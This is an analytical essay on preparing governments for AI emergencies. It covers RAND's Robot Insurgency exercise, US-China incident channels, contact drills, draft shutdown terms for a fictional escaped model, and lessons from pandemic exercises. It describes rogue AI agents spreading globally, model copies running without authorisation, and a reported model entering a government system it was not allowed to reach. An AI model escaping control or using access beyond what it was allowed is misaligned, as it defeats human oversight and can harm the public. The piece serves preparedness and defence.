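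The other assumption is that the runs are independent. RAND made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and its courses of action after each run to sharpen the discussion. Such changes improve an exercise, but they also mean that later groups play a version partly based on what earlier groups said. If the same people also write the scenario, lead the discussion and interpret the notes, their habits can affect every run. Ten sessions with one facilitator may therefore give less information than four sessions with a different facilitator each time.

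### Who played, and what their decisions changed

Organisers also choose their players. Of the 50 people in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, some of them junior. The mix varied between runs, from a group made up entirely of officials to one with 11 analysts and one official.

RAND looked mainly for people whose offices dealt with AI or national security, then added people whom invitees or its own experts recommended. This is a sensible way to find informed players, but officials who have never thought about AI may react differently, and they could well be in charge when something happens. Donors who worry about dangerous AI partly funded these runs, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in AI companies. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings, but organisers can reassure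 readers more by also seeking out sceptical players.

The 239 participants in the early Day After study included military officers, congressional staff, journalists and some foreign officials. Millot and colleagues had chosen them deliberately and said that the findings had no statistical relevance. They believed only that they had found the main schools of thought in Washington. Two Moonshots probably supports a similar claim. It shows that some informed Americans would counter China and others would seek an understanding, but not how many hold each view or which side would prevail.

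Players' choices also change very little in a Day After exercise. A group that recommends shutting down half the country's delivery robots doesn't find out whether the order worked, whom it hurt or how the public reacted. In Robot Insurgency, the rogue agents have spread around the world by the second turn, whatever players advised in the first. So nobody can learn from these sessions which advice would have worked.

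There is no opponent either. Thomas Schelling, quoted in the companion posts to *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game*, argued that a proper game needs at least two separate groups, neither of which knows everything the other is planning. Without that separation, a game can't produce misunderstanding, bargaining or threats, which are what two governments would most need to practise before an AI emergency. If an exercise has to help countries learn what to expect from each other, the organisers can keep the two turns but play them as a wargame, with each delegation in its own room.

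Careless wording can hide all these limits. Robert Levine, another RAND researcher quoted in the same blog, warned in the 1960s that readers will probably treat a game's result as a confirmed policy conclusion if the wording allows it. A phrase such as "participants emphasised the need for a back channel" could describe two people or fifty. An after-action report should record how many groups raised a point, whether anyone prompted them and who disagreed.

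### Finding missing procedures

RAND often does say how many groups raised a point in Robot Insurgency, and the numbers show why frequency can mislead.

| Groups that raised it | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| All four | A way to find out who was responsible, a way to shut down selected machines, a way to strike back at the AI, and cooperation with China |
| Two | Plans for talking to the public |
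| One | Secure communications |

Only one group noticed that a rogue AI with this much reach would probably also have compromised the telephone and data networks. Nearly everything else the players wanted, including the back channel to Beijing, depended on those networks. An organiser who ranked the findings by how many groups raised them would have put this one last, although it should worry anyone setting up an incident channel.

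The example also shows that these exercises are good at finding missing procedures. One group is enough, because once someone notices that a procedure seems to be missing, other people can check whether it exists. They can ask the telecommunications ministry how the government would reach its partners if it couldn't trust the ordinary networks. The answer doesn't depend on how many groups thought of the question or how the organisers chose them.

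The players in Robot Insurgency didn't know which infrastructure was most vulnerable or how to take it offline, so they used a general list of critical sectors from the Department of Homeland Security. They also didn't know whether the government could shut down selected vehicles and robots, or whether a company would have to do it, perhaps one based abroad. They had no rules of engagement for a threat that wasn't a state, a criminal or a person. In Europe, ministers lacked a threshold for declaring a crisis and a way to check a developer's claims.

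Some of these gaps may exist only in the players' knowledge. For example, another department might already have a good shutdown plan. This is still worth finding out, since a plan that nobody at the table has heard of won't help much in the first few hours. But the remedy would be a briefing, which takes much less work than writing a second plan.

Exercises are much weaker evidence about which remedy would work. RAND proposes running Robot Insurgency again with some groups able to trace an attack quickly, or with better-protected infrastructure. If enough groups played each version, with different facilitators and the same scenario, RAND could begin to compare the results. A multinational organiser could test an incident channel in the same way by giving it to only half the groups. If those groups still spent the first hour arguing about whether to use it, the sponsors would know that they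 also needed a rule about when to use it.

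## Testing real contacts and preparing emergency agreements

During an exercise, the exercise team assumes that an incident channel works, but in a real emergency someone has to answer the phone, understand a warning from abroad and know whom to contact next. Organisers can test whether people can do this by running a few drills in the months after the exercise. They can also turn the players' improvised promises into draft terms that a government could use at short notice.

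### From a phone list to a working contact

A contact test has five steps:

1. The organiser asks each government for the name, number and working languages of its duty officer and of a deputy. Someone then calls back on a number from another source, such as the foreign ministry's switchboard. Because AI can imitate a colleague's voice, the two offices also need a code word that they have agreed in person.
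2. A few weeks later, one office sends an unannounced test message, preferably at night or on a public holiday for the other side. Washington and Beijing are 12 or 13 hours apart, so office hours in the two capitals hardly ever overlap.
3. An evaluator records when a person acknowledged the message and when somebody gave a useful answer. An automatic reply counts as neither.
4. The sender passes on a sample warning that contains a request.
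5. The recipient writes down what has happened, what nobody knows yet and what the sender wants. The sender compares this with what it meant.

Organisers will be tempted to skip the last step once they know that the phone works. Suppose Norland sends Vella this message:

> TEST ONLY. Copies of an unreleased AI model are running on rented computers in Vella. A firm registered in Vella opened the accounts. We do not know who is responsible. Please keep the firm's records and reply by 12:00 UTC.

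Vella's officer replies within eight minutes, writing that Norland accuses a Vellan firm of stealing a model and wants the computers off by noon. The officer has added the accusation and mistaken a request to keep records for a request to switch off the machines. Switching them off could destroy some of the evidence. In a real emergency, the officer would have passed these errors on to Vella's minister.

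A warning may have to pass from the duty officer to an engineer and then to someone with the authority to act. Suppose each is available within the hour 90 per cent of the time. If their absences are independent, all three will be available 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). If each has an equally reliable deputy, someone will be available at every step 97 per cent of the time. The real figure will be lower, because a public holiday can make both the engineer and the deputy unavailable. A test should therefore sometimes continue until it reaches the person with the authority to act.

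Organisers should also test a second route that avoids the ordinary telephone and data networks, since an AI emergency may have compromised them.

The United Nations already runs a modest version of such tests for cyber incidents. Its members agreed in 2023 to create a global directory of contacts, which opened in May 2024. Each participating government can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one. The UN secretariat sends a "ping" about every six months to check that the contacts are current, and in 2025 it ran a simulation for them.

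The directory is a useful precedent because the United States, China and Russia all accepted it while accusing each other of cyberattacks. But a reply to a ping shows only that someone reads the messages, not that this person could get a data centre shut down or is the right person to ask about a runaway model. With tests six months apart, a number that stops working will go unnoticed for three months on average. Monthly tests would cut that to about two weeks. The operators of the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow exchanged test messages every hour.

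### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The channel between the United States and China most needs testing, but it has no public procedure to test. American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that they issued no joint statement and that the Chinese side pressed for looser American limits on technology exports. AI came up again when President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to Fudan University (2026), that summit brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw uncertain promise in the newly announced channels.

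The first US-China dialogue on AI took place during economic consultations in the United States in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). There, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line, Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports. Bessent hoped to start work on protocols for the main risks, such as runaway agents and attacks by non-state groups. Trade talks have the advantage of bringing senior officials together regularly, but a tariff dispute could also interrupt the AI dialogue.

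Trump and Xi Jinping confirmed the plan in Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use this term. China's State Council, however, wrote "AI" throughout. The Americans promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026".

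The difference in names could cause confusion in an emergency. A Chinese duty officer who receives a warning about an "SI incident" at three in the morning may wonder whether it covers a fairly ordinary model that has broken into a hospital's computer systems. Testing a sample warning would reveal the problem in an afternoon.

The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). That leaves open which route an officer should use if a military AI system causes an incident.

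In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had publicly said which incidents would require a warning, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert. The closest thing to a response time was the word "swiftly".

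A recent incident shows how hard it is to set a threshold. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Washington would have had to decide whether to use the channel. The harm was slight, but an American company's model had entered a government system, and Chinese investigators might well have suspected American intelligence. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack. A threshold based only on damage therefore seems too high. The two governments could agree to report any unauthorised entry by a model into the other's government systems, even if it did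 no harm.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but whether this counts as the November exchange depends on how one defines an exchange. Trump said afterwards that both favoured "minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions Xi's call to coordinate on AI security risks but no specific mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

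By early December there seemed to be no public report of a separate session of the dialogue. Officials may have met privately or settled the channel's rules without publishing them. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could announce a successful test message. That would be a small result, but easier to verify than another general promise.

### A standing dialogue and some unanswered phones

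In a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, Godek and Elmgren call for a fuller arrangement, a standing US-China dialogue in which the two countries would define risks and incidents, share information routinely, set up procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. The governments would introduce the parts in phases.

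The September agreement provides for talks and a channel. The proposal adds definitions, so that both sides know when to use the channel, and a review of what happened when they used it. The review may be the more valuable addition, because if a warning goes unanswered for five hours, officials need a way to ask why without starting another dispute. The regular meetings would also give officials the habit of talking that Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for in *Before the first AI crisis*.

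Godek and Elmgren base their design partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. The agreement has lasted since 1998, but such talks can still fail. China suspended the meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. The two militaries therefore went twenty months without the meetings while bad relations made an accident especially dangerous.

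Telephone lines have had similar trouble. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, the American ambassador struggled to get senior Chinese officials to take his calls. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that a hotline to China had rung for hours in an empty room. China also refused a call during the balloon incident of 2023. A 2024 China-US Focus article concluded that an AI incident hotline would be "of questionable value" because of this kind of history.

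That judgement seems too pessimistic for some AI emergencies. In each of these cases, Beijing had a dispute with Washington and a reason to delay while it decided on a position. Chinese officials might answer much faster if a model that nobody controlled was attacking both countries. But they may not know this on the first day, and a warning from Washington could look like an excuse. A channel is therefore most likely to fail while the cause is unclear, when the two governments would need it most.

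Regular testing makes silence easier to interpret, though it can't force anyone to answer. If Beijing has answered eleven monthly tests within twenty minutes and doesn't answer the twelfth, Washington can suspect a political decision rather than a broken line. It can then try the embassy, a third government or the retired officials who know each other from Track 2 talks.

### Testing contacts among allies

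The G7 finance ministries could probably start sooner, since they have already practised for cyberattacks together and intend to do the same for AI. According to EconoTimes, banks are exposed because AI shortens the time between finding a software flaw and exploiting it, and because many banks depend on the same providers, so a single incident can reach several of them.

Sellers notes that the planned scenarios closely resemble the cyber catastrophes that insurers have modelled for years. Organisers could therefore borrow the insurers' loss estimates and spend their time on what the models may leave out. For example, a drill could test whether a bank supervisor in Rome can reach the night engineer of an American AI company whose model is failing at banks in four countries. The G7 can run such a drill before it finishes planning a full exercise.

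Britain wants a wider agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its G20 presidency in 2027. The aims that Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced on 30 November 2026 include human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents, but apparently not joint exercises. A commitment to disclose incidents would work better with a yearly contact test, which British negotiators could add with little effort.

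### Turning play into draft terms

Governments that want to halt an activity together need wording they can all accept, as well as a well-tested channel for messages. The European officials who played RAND's scenario found negotiations too slow for the crisis. An exercise gives delegations a chance to negotiate some of the wording in advance.

In the last hour of play, the facilitator can give each delegation a page with four headings: what has happened, what everyone will stop, what evidence each side will show, and when the agreement ends. The delegations fill it in separately for fifteen minutes, then swap pages and underline any words they couldn't accept. The facilitator combines the rest into one text and puts the disputed words in square brackets. After an exercise on Tessel's model, it might look like this:

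> 1. Copies of a model built by Tessel are running in Norland, Estmark and Vella without Tessel's permission. The three governments do not yet know who started them. This text does not assign blame.
> 2. At [hour], each government will shut down all known copies in its territory. Nobody, including Tessel, will run the model until this text expires.
> 3. Within two hours, each government will show the others its shutdown records and admit [one engineer] from each country to check them.
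> 4. This text expires [72 hours] after the shutdown. The three duty officers will speak one day before it expires.

The first clause includes only what all three governments can accept. Vella would refuse to sign a text that called the incident a theft by a Vellan firm, and Norland might refuse one that blamed Tessel. The Dalian exercise suggested that arrangements that depend on a confirmed cause start too late, so the text does not specify a cause.

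The halt covers every known copy without exception, so a breach is easy to recognise. The exercise team should still test it with difficult cases. For example, Tessel's engineers might say they must run a copy in a sealed room to learn how it spreads. Delegations may decide to allow this under foreign supervision, or they may find that nobody trusts the sealed room. They will settle this more easily in an exercise than while a real model is spreading.

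Evidence is the hardest part, because no single item proves that the model has stopped.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The rental company's shutdown records | Somebody switched off the listed machines | False records, or copies on other machines |
| Power readings from the data centre | A large group of machines stopped | A few machines still running |
| A visit by a foreign engineer | The records match the machines on site | Copies that moved before the visit |
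| A search using Tessel's technical description | Operators found no copies where they looked | A copy on a disconnected disk |

Delegations should decide which of these they would accept for a three-day halt. A government may accept weaker evidence for a short halt than for a permanent ban, which is one reason to include an expiry date. The date also makes signing easier for ministers who fear that a temporary measure will become permanent. But a fixed end could tempt someone to prepare to restart as soon as the halt ends, so the officers need to discuss an extension before the deadline.

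After the exercise, lawyers in each country can check whether their government has the power to do what the text describes. The organisers then store the text with the contact list and review both every year.

### Tessel's model, hour by hour

The timetable below applies these preparations to Tessel's escaped model. It assumes that the three countries share a time zone and that Norland refuses the company's request for 24 hours of silence.

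| Time | What happens | What the governments prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 08:00 | Tessel learns that copies are running in three countries | The duty officer's number, which Tessel uses too late |
| 11:00 | Tessel tells Norland's government | A rule that loss of control requires a warning even without damage |
| 11:30 | Norland warns Estmark and Vella, and says that the cause is unknown | Tested contacts and a standard form |
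| 12:00 | Both duty officers acknowledge the warning | A 30-minute limit, after which Norland calls the deputies |
| 12:30 | Both say what they understood, and Norland corrects one mistake | Practice with sample warnings |
| 14:00 | Engineers compare evidence, and the rental companies preserve records | Technical contacts in each country |
| 17:00 | Estmark's company says it can switch off within ten minutes, but the other copies may move | An understanding that nobody acts alone unless a copy attacks something |
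| 17:30 | Norland sends the draft terms with the disputed words still in brackets | The text from the exercise |
| 20:00 | All three governments approve a shutdown at 10:00 on Tuesday | The names of people who can commit each government |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | Vella's judge hears the case and orders the shutdown | Court papers that lawyers drafted in advance |
| 10:00 | All known copies go off together | A shared clock and an open call |
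| 12:00 | The governments exchange records, and Norland tells Tessel to supply the description for a wider search | Rules for protecting Tessel's trade secrets |
| Thursday, 10:00 | The duty officers discuss an extension | The fourth clause |
| Friday, 10:00 | The halt ends unless the governments have renewed it | The same clause |

The shutdown comes 22 and a half hours after Norland's warning. The governments spend two and a half of those hours agreeing on the text and then thirteen waiting for Vella's judge, so even a perfect draft would not bring the shutdown forward. If Vella had a judge on call who could hear the case at nine in the evening, all the copies could be off by ten, twelve hours earlier. An exercise can show Vella's officials that this change would help more than anything they could write into the agreement.

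The timetable also needs to cover what happens if the judge turns down the request. Norland and Estmark would then have to decide whether to switch off their machines anyway and risk the copies in Vella spreading. The duty officers shouldn't send the text through any system that the copies may be able to read, since it includes the shutdown time.

### How these preparations can do harm

Officials may treat a draft as a commitment. Norland might plan its response around a joint shutdown that Vella has discussed but never promised, and then feel betrayed when Vella hesitates. If the draft leaked to a newspaper, Vella's opposition could accuse the government of signing away control of its data centres. Organisers can reduce these risks by keeping the brackets and the invented names, leaving no space for signatures and writing "example, not approved by any government" on every page. But officials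 may also ignore a draft that nobody has approved. Governments could solve this by committing only to a procedure, such as answering a proposed halt within two hours, and leaving the terms open.

A frightened government may also treat silence on the channel as an admission of guilt, even though the other side's officer may be asleep, waiting for permission or cut off by the same incident. Both governments should write down in advance what happens after 30 and 60 minutes without an answer, and which protective steps each will take at home without waiting for a reply.

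Exercises and drills can also do harm by producing false warnings. In November 1979, a training scenario running on American warning computers looked like a real Soviet missile attack, and the air force launched fighters before officers discovered the mistake. In January 2018, an employee in Hawaii sent the public a real alert about an incoming missile during a drill. The drill message had contained both the word "exercise" and the sentence "This is not a drill". A test message should never include realistic wording that contradicts its label, and the recipient should repeat the word "test" before doing anything else.

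Governments can't wait for certainty either. Let *p* be the chance that an incident is real, *L* the harm from staying silent about a real one, and *C* the harm from a false warning. Sending a warning makes sense when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If silence about a real incident would do 19 times as much harm as a false warning, Norland should warn its neighbours once it thinks the chance that the copies are real is above 5 per cent. If the two harms are equal, it should wait until the chance is above 50 per cent.

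Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the formula implies that the first message should do little damage if it is mistaken. An officer can therefore make an early private request to preserve records, while a public warning or a demand to close a data centre needs better evidence. Recipients would still learn to ignore early messages if they received too many, and a hostile government could send a false warning to see how its rival responds.

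The drills should therefore also include withdrawing a warning. In Hawaii, officials needed 38 minutes to send the public a correction.

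## Acting on the findings, with the record of pandemic exercises

The officials who rehearsed the escape of Tessel's model now know that Vella needs a judge who can hear an urgent case at night. Vella will have one a year later only if someone is given the job of arranging it and the money to pay for it. In 2016, British health officials rehearsed an outbreak of a dangerous coronavirus and listed 12 actions to take, but never assigned them to anyone. Some were still undone when Covid-19 arrived four years later.

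*Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the inquiry and could compel ministers and officials to hand over their files. Nobody seems to have compared an AI exercise with a real emergency in this way, so pandemics offer the best evidence of what governments do after an exercise ends.

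### From the debriefing to the repair

In the Tessel exercise, the work after play would have five steps:

1. Before the debriefing starts, each delegation writes down what cost it the most time. Vella's team writes "waiting for the judge".
2. Within a few weeks, the organisers draft the after-action report and send it to the delegations, who may correct facts but not delete findings. In the shared version the organisers can write that one country had no judge on call, and give Vella the details privately.
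3. Each government names an official and a date for every recommendation it accepts. "Improve access to the courts outside office hours" is nobody's job, whereas "the head of the court service will publish a night rota by 1 September" is clearly somebody's. A government that rejects a recommendation writes down why.
4. Whoever controls the budget approves the money before the official accepts the deadline. A rota of judges costs little, but a team that can test AI models needs salaries every year.
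5. The organisers test the repair. At nine one evening, somebody phones Vella's duty judge with a fictional application. The task stays open until a judge has heard it.

Hallett wants British governments to publish a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it. The plan should list the body responsible for each step. Naming a person as well seems better, since colleagues can ask that person why the work is late. Hallett also wants all reports and plans in one online archive, because officials change jobs and their successors would otherwise have to relearn the same lessons.

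In a multinational exercise, no minister has authority over everyone responsible for acting on the findings. The organisers can ask each government to tell the others every six months which actions it has finished. Fear of embarrassment might be enough to make a government update a phone list, but probably not to make it pass a new law.

### Three exercises for an audience

The best-known pandemic exercises had no such procedure, because their organisers weren't testing any government's plan. Much the same group of American biosecurity experts ran Atlantic Storm, Clade X and Event 201. Eric Toner, who led Event 201, told Contagion that the exercises were "primarily educational tools" (*Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics*).

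| | Atlantic Storm | Clade X | Event 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and length | 14 January 2005, one day | 15 May 2018, one day | 18 October 2019, three and a half hours |
| Organisers | The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's Center for Biosecurity, with transatlantic partners | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | The same centre, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation |
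| Roles | Leaders of the United States, Canada, several European countries and WHO | Members and advisers of the US National Security Council | A board advising on the global response |
| Crisis | Terrorists release smallpox in several cities | Terrorists release an engineered virus that kills 150 million people | A new coronavirus spreads from bats to pigs to people and kills 65 million |
| Main recommendations | Strengthen WHO, stockpile vaccines and medicines, prepare leaders to communicate with each other and the public | Make new vaccines within months, strengthen public health and hospitals, control risky research | Use companies' capabilities, enlarge stockpiles, keep travel and trade going, make more vaccines, limit economic damage, counter false information |

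Atlantic Storm had the most international cast. Madeleine Albright, a former US secretary of state, played the American president, and Gro Harlem Brundtland played the head of WHO, a job she had once held. Some of the European players were members of parliament at the time, but none held the office they played. The players in Clade X were all Americans, and nearly all were former officials. Susan Brooks, then a member of the House of Representatives, was an exception.

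The 15 players in Event 201 came from different countries and professions. According to the biographies in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201*, three were serving government officials: George Gao, the head of China's disease control centre; Stephen Redd, a deputy director of its American counterpart; and Lavan Thiru, who represented Singapore's central bank in New York. Seven worked for companies, including UPS, Marriott and Lufthansa. The rest came from foundations and universities or had left government.

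A senior Chinese and a senior American health official took part in the same simulation of a coronavirus pandemic about ten weeks before Wuhan reported its first cluster of cases. There seems to be no public evidence that this helped. Gao, the Chinese official, spoke by phone in early January 2020 to Robert Redfield, who ran the US CDC and offered to send a team. American experts got into China only in mid-February, as part of a WHO mission. Gao apparently lacked the authority to invite the team himself, and an exercise that introduces two technical officials to each other doesn't give them that authority.

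Policy changes are also hard to attribute to these exercises. Atlantic Storm's organisers wanted a stronger WHO, and four months after the one-day exercise in Washington, WHO member states adopted the new International Health Regulations. But governments had been negotiating the revision for years, and the SARS epidemic of 2003 had given them a much stronger reason to finish it than the exercise did.

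The recommendations from Event 201 came too late for anyone to act on them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) published them on 17 January 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading. They had no deadlines, and the organisers addressed them to broad groups such as "governments" and "global business", so no particular official was responsible for carrying them out.

### Exercise Alice and the briefing nobody wrote

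Exercise Alice took place in London in February 2016. The players came from the Department of Health, the National Health Service in England and Public Health England, the agency then responsible for disease control. Scotland and Wales sent observers. In the scenario, three people arrived in hospital with MERS, a coronavirus disease that had killed about a third of known patients. The outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts.

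South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during a real MERS outbreak the year before, and the players asked how it had done this. They discussed putting people in hotels, checking temperatures at the border, and whether the law allowed the government to restrict anyone's movements. Their 12 actions included a plan for expanding testing, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation.

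The department was supposed to allocate these actions and didn't. Its most senior civil servant, Sir Christopher Wormald, told the inquiry that staff had partly carried out some of them. They had not completed the South Korean briefing or the quarantine plan. The department had paused related work on quarantine in East Asia while it decided which tasks mattered most. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, said nobody had taken steps before the pandemic to prepare laboratories for a surge in testing.

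The briefing is the most frustrating omission because Korean officials could have explained their country's response in an afternoon if the organisers had invited them. In September 2020 the department admitted that a fuller understanding of Asian countries' responses might have helped it start building testing systems sooner. This is a good practical argument for multinational exercises, even if the participants don't build relationships.

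### What became of the lessons from Cygnus

Eight months after Alice, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. They included staff from 13 government departments, the devolved governments, eight local emergency partnerships and six prisons. The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the British government's crisis committee. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

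The evaluators listed 22 lessons and concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Prime Minister Theresa May and other ministers discussed pandemic flu in February 2017, but Hallett found no reference to that central conclusion in the record of their meeting.

Cygnus did at least lead to a follow-up body. In March 2017 the ministers' committee had officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, with a work plan and a deadline of early 2018. Readers can trace the main items from both exercises through Hallett's evidence.

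| Task | State by January 2020 |
|---|---|
| Draft emergency legislation (Cygnus) | Done |
| Plan for large numbers of deaths (Cygnus) | Partly done |
| Plan extra capacity in hospitals and social care (Cygnus) | Incomplete |
| Update the 2011 influenza strategy (Cygnus) | Incomplete |
| Consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home (ministers, February 2017) | Missing from the board's work plan |
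| Plan for pandemics with different characteristics (ministers, February 2017) | Missing from the work plan |
| Consider more radical ways to limit transmission (ministers, February 2017) | Missing from the work plan |
| Write a briefing on South Korea (Alice) | Incomplete |
| Compare quarantine with voluntary isolation (Alice) | Incomplete |

By the government's count, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete in June 2020. Scotland, which kept its own list, had eight incomplete when the pandemic began.

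When the government needed emergency powers in March 2020, its lawyers could start from the finished draft bill, and Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week. A few lawyers can draft a bill, but adding places in care homes requires money, staff and the agreement of many local authorities. Governments will probably finish the documents on any follow-up list before they build the capabilities, so a count of completed tasks can make a country look readier than it is.

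Money and attention both ran short. Katharine Hammond, the official in charge of civil emergencies, warned in August 2017 of a "lack of resource" from the health department. The ministers' committee that had ordered the work never met after February 2017, and the board didn't meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that hearing about the board had reassured him. A minister would learn more by asking when such a board last met and what it has finished since.

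Several witnesses blamed the delay on Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal, which took staff from pandemic work. Ministers pointed out that the operation also helped, because the government recruited about 15,000 people who could later move to the pandemic response and came to understand its medical supply chains better. But the board had already missed its deadline before this planning intensified in late 2018, and Hallett concludes that it would have finished late even without Yellowhammer.

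Secrecy made matters worse. The Local Government Association, which represents councils in England and Wales, obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020, and it didn't learn of Alice until 2022. Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, said knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning. Only eight of the 42 local partnerships had taken part in Cygnus, so most of the people who would have to find the extra beds had not been in the exercise or read its findings.

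### Crimson Contagion

The US health department's exercise came much closer to the pandemic. Crimson Contagion ran from January to August 2019 and ended with four days of play involving 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and dozens of hospitals. All the governments taking part were American. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus back from China, and it made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000.

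In March 2020, The New York Times published the department's draft after-action report, dated October 2019. Officials had disagreed about whether the health department or FEMA, the federal emergency agency, was in charge, and they hadn't known where the money for a response would come from. States hadn't known how to ask for equipment, and American factories couldn't make enough masks and syringes.

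These problems returned within months. In March 2020 the White House moved control of the response from the health department to FEMA. The health department said the national stockpile held about one per cent of the masks that a severe pandemic would require. The White House later cited a September 2019 executive order as evidence that it had acted, but the order concerned influenza vaccines, which were little help against a coronavirus.

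Even a diligent government could not have built mask factories between October and January, but it could have decided who was in charge. An after-action report should therefore separate fixes that need a decision from those that need construction.

### Did the exercises foresee the pandemic, or prepare for the wrong one?

Critics often say that governments ignored warnings of Covid-19 from pandemic exercises, and there is a good deal of truth in this for Britain. In June 2003, after the country's first SARS case, players in Exercise Shipshape raised contact tracing, protective equipment and a plan for care homes. Hallett finds that testing, isolation, border controls and hospital capacity came up repeatedly until 2016. British officials had years to act on these warnings, whereas American officials had only months after Crimson Contagion.

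Nobody foresaw this pandemic, however. The exercises identified weaknesses that many kinds of outbreak would expose, but they missed some of the largest. No British exercise before 2020 covered mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. A government that had acted on every lesson from Cygnus would still have had to invent its lockdown rules in March 2020. Choosing which recommendations to act on was also harder than it looks in hindsight, because officials had dozens from different exercises and didn't know which ones the next emergency would require.

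Hallett makes nearly the opposite criticism, that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She is right about Cygnus, which started so late in the outbreak that players could not practise stopping the virus, and the national strategy covered only influenza. But officials had also rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in Alice, and Scotland did so again in 2018. Care homes would have needed staff and protective equipment in an influenza pandemic too, and work on the same 14 lessons would still have been incomplete if influenza had struck in 2020.

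Rehearsing the right disease doesn't guarantee good advice either. Event 201 simulated a coronavirus that people with mild symptoms could pass on, which was close to Covid-19. Its organisers recommended keeping travel and trade going, and warned about "unjustified border measures". Witnesses told Hallett that early travel restrictions, combined with testing and quarantine, had helped Taiwan limit the spread. Taiwan is an island with recent experience of SARS, so its methods might not have worked everywhere. But a government that followed Event 201's advice could have closed its borders too late.

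Both criticisms overlook how little effort it would have taken to compare the two exercises. According to Hallett, nobody in the health department or Public Health England looked at Alice and Cygnus together and asked how the country might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. Each report described half of the problem. A government that has rehearsed an AI-enabled cyberattack one year and an escaped model the next could spend two hours reading both reports and working out what it would do if criminals stole a model and then lost control of it.

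### How Event 201 became a conspiracy theory

The organisers of Event 201 ran it openly. They announced it beforehand, named the players, invited nearly 130 people to watch in a New York hotel and streamed it live. When a real coronavirus appeared soon afterwards, some people found the videos and concluded that the sponsors had known about the pandemic in advance or planned it. The story appealed to them more because the Gates Foundation and a senior Chinese official had been involved. *Plandemic: Indoctornation*, a conspiracy film released in August 2020, brought the story to a large audience.

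The coincidence is less strange than it looks. The organisers had modelled their virus largely on SARS, and after SARS and MERS a coronavirus was an obvious choice. Suppose that institutes around the world hold four public pandemic exercises a year at random times, and that one in four uses a coronavirus. The chance that at least one exercise of any kind falls in the ten weeks before a real outbreak is 1 − e^(−4 × 10/52), or about 54 per cent. For a coronavirus exercise it is 1 − e^(−10/52), or about 17 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show that chance can explain the timing without a plot.

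The fictional outbreak also differed from the real pandemic in its details. It began on Brazilian pig farms, and no vaccine was possible in its first year, whereas Britain began vaccinating people in December 2020.

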